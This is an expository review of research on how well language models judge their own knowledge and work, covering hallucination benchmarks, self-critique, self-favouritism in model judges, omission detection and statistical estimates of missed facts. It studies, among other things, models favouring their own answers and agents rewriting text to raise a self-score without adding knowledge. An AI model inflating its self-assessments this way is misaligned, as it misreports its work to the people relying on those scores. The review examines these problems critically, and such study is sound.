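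The paper reports a significant gap between how well the models explain concepts and how well they answer questions about their explanations, but it doesn't quantify the gap, and nobody graded the explanations. It instead compares the models' accuracy with their accuracy on MMLU-Pro. Accuracy fell most in subjects where the models had started out strong, such as biology and psychology, and less in law and engineering. Some of this is expected whenever two tests correlate weakly, because the subjects with the highest scores on one test tend to be nearer the average on the other.

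The format may also have lowered the scores. In the paper's graph theory example, GPT-4o had to pick the correct statements from a list of ten. It found all five in the answer key, but a single mistake would presumably have made the whole answer wrong.

The models answered reworded questions consistently, with average scores from 0.85 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) to 0.97 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) on a scale where 1 means the same answer to every rewording. When a model contradicted its own answer key, it therefore often did so across rewordings, which suggests a stable disagreement between its explanation and its later answer more than random slips.

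Such a disagreement is a useful warning because the model must have been wrong at least once. Agreement is less informative because the model also wrote the answer key. If it has learned something false, it can repeat the error in the explanation, write a question about it and give the matching answer.

The questions also come only from what the explanation covers. A model that explains six of a table's ten columns writes questions about those six, so it could score 100% with four columns missing. A shorter explanation might even make the exam easier.

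### Signals that a model can answer a question

For five of the signals that Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared for deciding when to look something up, the table gives the Spearman correlation with whether Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly from memory, across the questions in each set:

| Signal | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
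| Mean entropy | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| SeaKR | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.47 | -0.22 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| AdaptiveRAG | 0.06 | 0.10 | -0.02 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| DRAGIN | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.03 | -0.07 | 0.01 | -0.01 |

Mean entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens, averaged over the answer. Lexical similarity measures how much several answers to the same question resemble each other. SeaKR draws on the model's internal states, and AdaptiveRAG uses a separate classifier to predict how much searching a question needs. These methods are only indirect evidence about self-scores, because none of them uses a rating the model writes down.

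The highest correlation is 0.47, for SeaKR on TriviaQA. The model answered 63.6% of those questions correctly, so even a perfect signal could have reached only about 0.83. But SeaKR did worse than chance on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where each answer requires combining several facts. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that internal states may contain little information about whether a model can answer such questions. The two simpler signals were never very accurate, but they did better than chance on all six datasets.

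The share of correct predictions can make a signal look better than it is. Most of the signals in the table made correct predictions for 88% to 90% of the MuSiQue questions. But the model knew so few of the answers that always predicting it didn't know would have been right 89% of the time.

A signal that works on one kind of question may also not work on another. When the researchers trained a classifier on the uncertainty scores from one set of questions and applied it to another, the final answers usually stayed about as good, but the classifier's predictions of what the model knew never improved and sometimes became much worse.

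### Answering only when confident

Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024. The best evidence on current models comes from a benchmark by the company Artificial Analysis, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It contains 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one.

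The main score, the Omniscience Index, is 100 × (correct answers - incorrect answers) / all questions. Partly correct answers and abstentions count as zero. An incorrect answer lowers the score as much as a correct one raises it, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%.

The benchmark's hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get fully right. It therefore shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, not what share of all its answers are wrong.

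At the launch in November 2025, only three of the 36 models had an index above zero. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index, 4.8, because it gave fewer wrong answers.

Models have since become much more knowledgeable. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, and it improved on GPT-5.4 mostly by knowing more facts. Later in 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5 as the leader, with an index of 43 and an accuracy of 65%. The table below includes unpublished figures calculated from the published ones using the benchmark's definitions.

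| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or no answer | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | -10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | -6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 63% | 43 |

By this measure, Claude Fable 5 has four times as much knowledge as Claude 4.5 Haiku, but when it lacks an answer, it is more than twice as likely to give a wrong one. Recognising gaps in knowledge is evidently a different ability from having more of it. The questions are deliberately hard, so these rates would not apply to everyday use.

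A low hallucination rate doesn't prove good self-knowledge either, because a model could get one by declining nearly every question, even if it couldn't tell what it knows from what it doesn't. The lowest rate on the same results page, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

The share of a benchmark's questions that a model chooses to answer is a rough, implicit estimate of how many of the answers it knows. GPT-5.5 answered at least 94% of the questions and got 57% right. Claude Fable 5 answered at least 87% and got 65% right. A well-calibrated model would also answer some questions on which it was only 60% or 70% sure, so these gaps don't measure overconfidence exactly. This estimate is also easier for a model to make than a rating of how complete its knowledge is, because the benchmark supplies the list of questions. No model in these tests had to rate its overall understanding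 of a subject.

The most recent result departs sharply from this pattern. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4.2%, the lowest of any model that answers at least 45% of the questions correctly. This result is from the benchmark's new version 1.1, also by Artificial Analysis, and may not be comparable with those in the table. If the definition of the rate hasn't changed, the model gives wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all the questions, and at least 95% of its answers are right, leaving aside the partly correct ones. It would then be far better than GPT-5.5 at declining questions it can't answer. The figure needs confirmation, because it comes from a news site and the public can't yet use the model.

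## Experiments on models judging their own work

A model's self-score can be too high because the model favours its own work, or because it overlooks the same gaps in any model's work. Having another model do the scoring can correct for the first cause, but not for gaps that the other model also overlooks. To tell these causes apart, researchers have models judge both their own and other models' output, or they measure separately how well a model writes, judges and explains.

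### Writing, judging and explaining

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries. Each model learned both tasks, so the critic should have known whatever the author knew. The researchers compared three measures:

- Generator (G) is the average quality of the model's summaries.
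- Discriminator (D) is the quality the model reaches by writing two summaries, estimating how likely each is to be flawed, and keeping the one less likely to be.
- Critique (C) is the quality it reaches by writing two summaries and a criticism of each. A person rates the criticisms, and the summary with the less serious one wins. An invalid criticism counts as the least serious.

D resembles a self-score, and C a written self-critique. The gap between G and D shows whether a model can identify its poorer summaries, and the gap between G and C shows whether its critiques help a person identify them. If D is higher than C, the model's judgments reflect flaws that its critiques don't describe.

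D and C were both higher than G except where a model couldn't do the task at all, so the models had some ability to judge their own work. D was higher than C on the summaries and on a logic puzzle, but lower on addition and on multiple-choice reading questions. D was higher on the summaries even though a person filters out invalid criticisms in C, while the model works alone in D. The gap between D and C on the summaries stayed about the same as models grew. Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge they don't express as criticism, although they warn that a discriminator can also use cues such as writing style without finding any flaw.

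These comparisons are all between answers to the same question, so they don't show whether a model can tell which subjects it describes badly.

The study also found that people miss flaws in the model's summaries. Without help, they criticised 54% of the summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. When they saw the model's criticisms, they criticised 78% and the average rating fell to 4.9. Most of the model's criticisms were about coverage, for example that a summary of a story's setting should mention that the setting is a video game. Some human grades used to check self-scores may therefore be too generous about omissions.

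Later research on reasoning problems was less encouraging. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites Huang and colleagues, who found that models often struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback, and Tyen and colleagues, who found that models can correct errors once shown where the errors are.

### Self-critique and critique of others

Tang and colleagues have a model critique a solution and write a corrected one, and they count the critique as successful if the corrected answer is right. They chose this test because a critic can reach the right verdict for bad reasons. When people checked critiques from an earlier benchmark, 26% had the right verdict but were of low quality.

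The experiments tested six models on eight sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions. In self-critique, each model reviewed its own answers. In cross-critique, it reviewed other models' solutions, half of them correct and half wrong.

| Model | Own first answers | After self-critique | After cross-critique (starting from 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
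| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

Five of the six models made their own answers worse on average, correcting few of their mistakes and changing a larger number of right answers to wrong ones. Cross-critique raised accuracy by 5.1 to 15.6 percentage points, but this isn't comparable with the change from self-critique because the starting points differ. The wrong answers in self-critique were also on questions that the critic had just answered wrong, whereas another model's mistake might be on a question that the critic can easily answer.

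A critic can also improve another model's solution by solving the problem again. Four of the six models were more accurate in their own first answers than after cross-critique. The gains from cross-critique are therefore weak evidence that the models are good at finding errors.

OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, seems to be the exception. Its gains came mostly from two sets of questions, College Math (24.0 points) and ARC (19.4 points), on which its first answers were far worse than any other model's. On the other six sets, its accuracy fell by an average of 2.9 points. Its first attempts may have had a problem that any second attempt would have fixed.

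*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of authorship by placing the same error either in the model's own output or in text from somebody else. Models often corrected the error only when it came from somebody else. The paper calls this a blind spot and reports a rate of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), the blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. Much of the problem therefore seems to be that models don't start checking, even when they know enough to find the error.

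### Separating favouritism from quality

A model that gives its own answers higher scores than other models' answers isn't necessarily biased, since its answers may be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate the two explanations with a regression. In simplified form, it is

judge's score = a + b × human score + c (if the judge wrote the answer) + d (if a related model wrote it)

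Here a is the judge's general leniency, b is how closely its scores follow human ratings, c is how much it favours its own answers, and d is how much it favours answers from models in the same family. Suppose a is 0, b is 0.8 and c is 0.25, and people rate the judge's own answer and an unrelated model's answer at 0.5 each. The judge would give 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to the other. The full version estimates these terms from all the data together and allows for differences between the qualities being rated.

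The researchers applied the method to 5,364 answers from nine models, which also served as judges. Three people rated each answer on six qualities, including completeness. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet hardly did, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers more harshly than others. The paper plots the estimated bias for each model and describes its size as comparable to 0.02. A bias that small could still change which of two good models ranked higher, because average scores mostly lay between 0.90 and 1.0. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their own families, so switching to another judge from the same company doesn't remove the bias.

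Errors in the human ratings could produce part of this pattern. If the ratings understate how good a strong model's answers are, the regression counts the model's accurate high scores for itself as favouritism. Rating errors would likewise make a weak model seem too harsh on itself. However, GPT-3.5, a weaker model, still favoured itself, and the main results held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human ratings with ratings by judges from other model families.

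The judges' completeness scores had a rank correlation above 0.4 with the human ratings. This correlation covers the answers of all nine models, so most of the scores weren't from a model judging its own answers. It may also be close to the highest these human ratings allow, since the raters' completeness scores had a correlation of only 0.47 with those of more experienced raters on a subset of the answers.

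The method measures favouritism, not accuracy. A judge that overlooks the same omissions in every model's answers would have a high a but a c of zero. On a ten-point scale, favouritism of 0.02 would amount to 0.2 points, while the critic in Zuin and colleagues' simulation lowered its score by about 0.7 points when it was given the true description. The models and tasks differ, but gaps in a critic's knowledge may affect its scores more than favouritism does.

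### Who draws up the list of required facts

*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026) measured the completeness of summaries of Arabic texts. Each judge listed the factual claims in the original article, then decided which of them the summary supported. Completeness was the share of claims it judged to be supported.

The paper reports that models rated their own summaries higher than other judges did, but its table gives little support for this. GPT-4o gave its own summaries 0.16, the lowest score any judge gave them. ALLaM, a model specialised in Arabic, gave its own summaries 0.82, the highest score any judge gave them. But ALLaM was lenient with every model, and it scored Claude's summaries higher than its own.

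The last column estimates the score each judge would give its own summaries if it didn't favour them. This estimate is the judge's average score plus the average score its summaries received from all judges, minus the overall average of 0.357, which roughly corrects for the judge's leniency and the summaries' quality.

| Judge | Claims listed per article | Average score given | Score for own summaries | Predicted score |
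|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | 14.0 | 0.29 | not tested | not tested |
| ALLaM | 15.7 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2-72B | 15.8 | 0.37 | not tested | not tested |
| Jais-70B | 15.8 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Llama-70B | 15.9 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 22.4 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Only Jais scored its own summaries above the prediction, by about 0.03.

The differences between the judges are much larger. Gemma listed an average of 14 claims and GPT-4o listed 22 from the same articles. A summary that covers five claims found on both lists is 36% complete by the shorter list and 23% complete by the longer one. A critic that draws up the list of required facts therefore affects the score through the length of that list, even if it checks every fact correctly.

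How strictly a judge checks each claim can affect the score more than how many claims it lists. ALLaM, Qwen, Jais and Llama all listed about 16 claims per article, but the average scores they gave ranged from 0.23 to 0.80. The judges agreed more on how the summarising models ranked. All six gave Jais's summaries the lowest average score, and five gave ALLaM's the highest. A self-score of 0.8 could therefore result from a good description, a short list of claims or lenient checking.

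### A small model ranking its own answers

In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with 1.7 billion parameters and no training in following instructions, rank its own answers so that they could use the ranking to train it. The model wrote eight answers to each question and compared them in pairs. The researchers used only questions where all eight answers were correct, so the ranking had to depend on qualities such as clarity and efficiency. They compared the model's ranking with that of a larger model, Qwen3-30B.

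On chains of additions and subtractions, the average rank correlation between the small model's ranking and the larger model's was 0.15. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it was -0.20, so the small model tended to prefer answers that the larger one ranked lower. The larger model can also misjudge answers, and the two may disagree about matters of taste. The answers also varied little in quality, which makes a high correlation hard to reach. The small model compared each pair of answers only once, so any tendency to prefer the first answer would have distorted its ranking.

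Training the small model on its own rankings tests them without relying on the larger model's judgments. One method trained the small model to reproduce a full ranking of its answers. With its own ranking, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 67.8% to 55.4%. It fell less with a random ranking, to 64.6%, and rose to 70.3% with the larger model's ranking. Another method used only the best and worst answers, and with it the small model's own ranking raised accuracy slightly, to 69.3%.

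The small model's token probabilities matched the larger model's judgments better than its verdicts did. Hiss and colleagues ranked the answers by how certain the small model had been while writing them, and this ranking had a correlation with the larger model's judgments of 0.44 on the sums and 0.56 on GSM8K. This resembles the earlier finding that a model can respond to flaws it doesn't describe. But judges also tend to prefer predictable text, so part of the agreement may come from a shared preference for conventional answers. None of this tests whether a model can estimate how complete its knowledge is, and a result from such a small model is weak evidence about current large ones.

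### Why omissions are harder to find than errors

A critic can find an error by checking whether a statement is true, but to find an omission it must think of something the text might have left out and then confirm that the text doesn't cover it.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) measures this difference with 240 answer keys, each listing all the acceptable answers to a question. The researchers added two wrong answers to one version of each key and removed two right answers from another. They asked models to correct both versions and an unaltered key that needed no changes.

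| Model | Wrong answers found | Missing answers found | Unneeded additions to each unaltered key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.5 |

The largest model found more of the missing answers, but it also suggested many more additions to keys that were already complete, so some of its success may have come from guessing more. The paper describes a six- to sevenfold difference between errors and omissions at every model size, but the difference for the 72B model is only 2.3-fold. The researchers also tried a more advanced model and showed reviewers the full pool of possible answers. This changed the ratio, but omissions remained harder to find after accounting for false alarms.

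### Whether a fresh context or a checklist helps

One proposed remedy is to show the description to the model in a new conversation, or to a second model, so that the critic isn't committed to its earlier text. *Self-Correction Bench* suggests that this can help with errors. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) did not find the same for omissions in notes that AI systems write for doctors. A second model read the transcript of a consultation and the note, and looked for problems, so it had a fresh context and also the source, which most self-scoring models lack.

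The researchers paired each flawed note with a correct one that was otherwise identical, and measured how often the judge gave the flawed note the lower score, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, the results were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Rewording the instructions, combining several votes and automatically optimising the prompt didn't make the judges usable for detecting omissions.

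This is compatible with Saunders and colleagues' finding that most of their model's criticisms concerned coverage, because their model had to criticise every summary, and nearly any summary leaves something out. Naming one omission is easier than telling whether a note omits something important.

A checklist did help a model find omissions. Fox and colleagues first had the model list the facts established in the transcript, then check separately whether each one was present in the note, so it no longer had to search for omissions directly. The model named the missing fact and its severity, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. The method still failed when the note restated the missing fact somewhere else.

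*AbsenceBench* (2025) supports the same explanation. Models were poor at finding deleted content, especially when little was missing, but did much better when a placeholder marked each gap. *AbsenceBench* suggests that a model's attention mechanism, which relates parts of a text to each other, has nothing to attend to where content is missing. A table's column names work somewhat like placeholders.

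The checklist in the medical test came from a transcript that contained every required fact. A model describing a subject from memory has no such source, so its checklist has to come from the same knowledge as its description. The checklist may include facts that the description left out, but it can't include facts missing from that knowledge. A second model could supply some of those missing facts.

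## When a self-score can stand in for a check

Suppose a company has a model describe 1,000 data tables and score the completeness of each description, and nobody has checked any of them. The scores might match the true completeness exactly, or the least complete descriptions might have the highest scores. The company would see the same 1,000 numbers either way, so it can't tell which is true from the scores alone. To rely on them, it needs either some graded cases of its own or an assumption that the scores are as accurate here as in cases somebody else has graded.

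### Why more scores don't help

Statisticians call this an identification problem. Several different truths fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind doesn't rule any of them out. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) proved a related result for models applied to a new kind of data in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Without graded cases from the new data, estimating a model's accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best possible predictor, so every method rests on an assumption about how the new data differ from the old. Their own method learns a confidence threshold from graded cases and estimates accuracy as the share of new cases above it. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but they still depend on the old threshold suiting the new data.

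Asking more models doesn't solve the problem either. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) considers groups of AI agents that screen items for a human expert. It assumes that the agents share the same representation of the items, and that their verdicts depend on the truth only through this representation. In that case, the pattern of verdicts is the same whether the consensus is right or wrong. Suppose columns named "status" record an order's status in 70% of tables and an account's status in the other 30%, and nothing the agents see distinguishes the two. Any number of agents, however they vote, will be wrong about at least 30% of these columns.

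Grades narrow the range of possible pass rates much more if the company chooses the cases at random. Suppose it grades 200 of the 1,000 descriptions and 160 pass. The other 800 could all fail or all pass, so the grades alone show only that between 16% and 96% of the descriptions are acceptable. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for these limits. If the company picked the 200 at random, the 95% interval is roughly 75% to 85%. Random selection is also an assumption, but the company can ensure that it holds.

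### What has to carry over

A correlation from earlier graded cases is useful only if the new cases resemble them in whatever affects the link between score and truth. Several things can change that link:

- **The model.** A result for GPT-4o mini may not hold for its successors, or for an updated model with the same name.
- **The prompt.** A new rubric, or a request for a list of gaps before the score, can change both the scores and their order.
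- **The topic.** One of the signals that Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested was informative on some sets of questions but worse than chance on another.
- **The difficulty.** A correlation that comes from telling easy subjects from hard ones may vanish if all the new subjects are hard.

The guaranteed ranges that Kim and colleagues computed for search agents depend on the same kind of resemblance.

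Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, worked out the error that follows when cases differ. They studied language models that judge whether an agent has completed its task. Evaluators often measure such a judge's error rates once, on hand-graded cases, and then correct its verdicts on every agent with the formula

corrected success rate = (p + t - 1) / (s + t - 1)

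where p is the share of attempts the judge passes, s is the share of real successes it recognises, and t is the share of real failures it recognises.

Suppose s was 0.85 and t was 0.90 on the graded cases. A new agent succeeds 60% of the time, but its attempts are longer, and the judge passes only 45% of its successes while still passing 10% of its failures. The judge therefore passes 0.60 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.10, or 31%, of the attempts. The formula then gives 0.21/0.75, or 28%, which is less than half the true rate. The correction was accurate for the graded cases, but here it makes the estimate slightly worse than the raw 31%.

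Changes this large do seem to occur. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis, which they didn't rerun, of three judges of web agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of attempts, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third.

In a partly simulated test with four agents, the corrected rates were off by as much as 0.245, and ranking the agents by those rates never gave the correct order in 250 repetitions. Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each kind of case would help, but it takes many grades. With 48 kinds of case, 600 graded cases adequately covered only 21% of the new attempts, and 4,800 covered 80%. A random human audit of 12% of the new attempts did much better, with an average error of about 0.02. Someone with a limited budget should therefore probably grade a few of their own cases before looking for a large set of someone else's.

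Optimising for a self-score can stop it from predicting accuracy, even if the model, prompt and subjects stay the same. The simplest case is choosing the highest-scoring of several versions. If an agent writes ten versions of equal quality and its scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. An agent that rewrites its description until the score is high enough may also make changes that raise the score without adding knowledge, such as deleting "probably" from a guess.

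Training on self-scores raises the same danger. Hiss and colleagues trained a small model to reproduce its own rankings, and it got worse at school mathematics. A correlation measured before any such optimisation may not hold afterwards, because the text it was measured on had not been adapted to the score. Developers therefore need to grade a new random sample after optimising.

### How many graded cases are enough

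The usual way to put a confidence interval around a correlation r is Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 - r)). For n independent cases, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n - 3). If the observed correlation is 0.5 across 50 cases, z is 0.549 and its standard error is 0.146, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.263 to 0.835. Converting these limits back gives an interval for the correlation of 0.26 to 0.68.

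The last column below shows how many random pairs of descriptions the self-score would put in the right order at each end of the interval, assuming both scores follow bell curves.

| Graded cases | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.5 | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 | 52% to 78% |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 | 58% to 74% |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 61% to 72% |
| 200 | 0.39 to 0.60 | 63% to 70% |

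The intervals for Spearman's rho are slightly wider, and ties widen them further. Halving the width takes about four times as many cases.

If the true correlation is 0.5, about 29 graded cases give an 80% chance of showing that it isn't zero. Many users could grade that many, but a nonzero correlation only shows that the score contains some information about accuracy. Even with 50 cases, the company couldn't tell a barely useful score from a fairly good one.

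Someone who wants to know only the average quality of the descriptions can use the self-score to decide how to sample them for grading. Choi and colleagues tested this approach using models' stated confidence on multiple-choice questions. The models were badly calibrated. On questions that included images, all eight overestimated their accuracy on average, Claude Sonnet 5 by 10 percentage points and one model by almost 60. But answers with higher confidence were generally more likely to be right, so the researchers grouped the answers by confidence, graded a random sample from each group, and weighted each group's accuracy by its size. This method doesn't require the confidence figures to be accurate.

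GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the text questions correctly. Grading 200 answers, sampled from each confidence group in proportion to its size, gave an estimate of that accuracy with a typical error of 2.46 percentage points. Random sampling that ignored confidence would give an error of about 2.76 points with 200 grades, and would need about 250 to match 2.46. Taking equally many answers from each group gave an error of 4.56 points, because most of the answers were in a few large groups. Self-scores can therefore save some grading, but a poor sampling plan adds more error than they remove.

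### Choosing which cases to review and certifying one

A self-score that has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality is useful for sorting many descriptions. Under the bivariate normal model, a description whose self-score is z standard deviations above average has an expected quality 0.5z standard deviations above average. The top tenth of self-scores averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so keeping only those descriptions raises mean true quality by 0.88 standard deviations. A score perfectly correlated with quality would raise it by 1.755, so the correlation equals the share of the possible gain achieved by using the self-score.

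To put this in terms of completeness, suppose the company's descriptions are 60% complete on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

| Task | Using self-scores | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| Average completeness of the tenth that the company keeps | 73% | 60% |
| Share of that tenth that really is in the top tenth | 32% | 10% |
| Share of the worst fifth that reviewers find by checking one fifth of the descriptions | 44% | 20% |
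| Chance that one chosen description is at least 90% complete (self-score two standard deviations above average) | 12% | 2% |

Reviewers who start with the lowest self-scores would find more than twice as many of the worst descriptions as reviewers who choose at random, but would still miss over half. This is a reason to check a few high-scoring descriptions too.

Certifying a single description is much harder. A self-score two standard deviations above average raises the description's expected completeness to 75%, but the 95% range still runs from about 50% to 100%. That range is only 13% narrower than it would be without the self-score.

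Real scores can also be less useful than their correlation suggests. Landesberg (2026, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*) had a language model score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, then picked the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Across all the answers, the scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference grades, but picking by score gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picking would have given.

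Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27. The judge also gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, having the judge compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. An agent that writes several descriptions of the same table should therefore probably compare them directly instead of scoring each one separately.

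### Estimating the total from two runs

A second run can provide evidence about what the first one missed. Suppose one run finds 40 facts and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The second run found half of the first run's facts. If it also found half of all the facts there are, its 30 facts imply a total of 60. The general formula is

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found in each run and n₁₂ is the number found in both. This capture-recapture formula, known as the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, is the one behind the earlier example of the marked fish. According to Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, Petersen devised the method in 1896 to count fish migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark, and Lincoln devised it independently in 1930 to count waterfowl. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions later uses, including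 estimates of the number of faults in software and of relevant articles on a topic.

Together the two runs found 50 different facts, which is 83% of the estimated 60. But the formula assumes that the runs are independent, and two runs of the same model share its training and tendencies. If there were really 100 facts, 40 of which neither run could have found, the overlap and the estimate would be the same, but the true completeness would be 50%.

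Chang and Zhang show what survives when the runs aren't independent. They assume only that a fact found in one run is at least as likely as other facts to turn up in the other. The number of missed facts is then at least

found only in the first × found only in the second / found in both

which here is 20 × 10 / 20, or 10. The 83% is therefore the highest completeness that fits the data, apart from sampling error. If the runs specialise, for example because the company told one agent to search contracts and another to search emails, they will overlap little and the formula can greatly overstate what is missing.

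Their worked example has three AI reviewers, who nominate 200 of the 1,000 papers submitted to an invented conference. Human experts accept 120 of the 200. Of these 120, each reviewer alone nominated 30, each pair nominated another 6 that the third did not, and all three nominated 12. So among the accepted papers that the third reviewer did not nominate, the first two found 30 each on their own and 6 together. This implies that the three reviewers missed at least 30 × 30 / 6, or 150, acceptable papers, and so found at most 120 of 270, or 44%. They might have found only 13%, because the experts could conceivably have accepted all 800 papers that no reviewer nominated.

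More runs don't remove the need for an assumption. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) warns that models which fit the observed overlaps equally well can imply arbitrarily different totals, and recommends giving no estimate when no assumption is defensible. Alternatively, experts could check a sample of what the agents left out. By judging a random 192 of the 800 other papers, they could estimate the number missed to within 50 with 95% confidence, without any assumption about the reviewers. This method requires a fixed collection of documents to sample from, which a model describing a subject from memory doesn't have.

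False facts also distort the estimate. If each run in the earlier example invented 5 of its facts and the other run didn't repeat them, the real counts would be 35 and 25, with the same 20 in common. The estimated total would fall from 60 to about 44, and the runs' 40 real facts would make up 91% of it. So someone has to check that each fact is true before applying the formula. This is easier than grading completeness, because it doesn't require a list of everything that should be there.

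### Counting the items that turn up once

With many runs, the facts that appear only once indicate how much is still to come. The Good–Turing estimate, which Good published in 1953, is

chance that the next mention is new = facts seen exactly once / all mentions so far

in the form given in *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015). If a model has made 200 mentions of facts about a subject and 20 facts have come up exactly once, about 10% of further mentions should be new. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) uses this formula in a study of language models, to estimate how much probability belongs to events that a sample doesn't contain.

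This 10% could come from a few fairly common missing facts or from hundreds of rare ones, so it doesn't show what share of the facts is missing. It is more useful for deciding whether to continue, and Chang and Zhang give a similar rule for whole runs. If k interchangeable runs have found f₁ correct facts that appear in just one run each, another run will add at most f₁/k new ones on average. After five runs with 15 such facts, a sixth would add at most three on average. The rule doesn't cover a different model or a new prompt, which might add many more.

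Estimating the number of unseen facts requires more of the counts. Let n₁ be the number of facts seen once, n₂ the number seen twice, and so on. The number of new facts in a further t times as many queries is approximately

t·n₁ - t²·n₂ + t³·n₃ - ...

With 30 facts seen once, 12 seen twice and 5 seen three times, doubling the number of queries (t = 1) should reveal about 30 - 12 + 5, or 23, new facts. When t is large, the terms become very large, and chance fluctuations make the estimate unreliable. Efron and Thisted, who estimated Shakespeare's vocabulary in 1976, developed a smoothed version of the estimate that shrinks the later terms.

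*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* applies the smoothed version to nine language models. The researchers asked each model 3,000 times for 50 human diseases, matched the answers to the Human Disease Ontology database, and estimated how many diseases the model would name in 100 times as many queries. The database lists 11,872 diseases, so we can also calculate the share each model named.

| Model | Diseases named | Estimated total | Named / estimated total | Named / database |
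|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 763 | 763 | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 298 | 306 | 97% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 523 | 706 | 74% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 589 | 1,096 | 54% | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,777 | 7,564 | 23% | 15% |

The model that seemed to have named everything had named 6% of the diseases in the database, and the one that seemed least complete had named the most. The ratio estimates how much of what a model could say it has already said, so a model that keeps repeating the same answers soon reaches 100%. The researchers didn't intend it as a measure of completeness. Qwen2.5-7B may also know diseases that this prompt didn't elicit.

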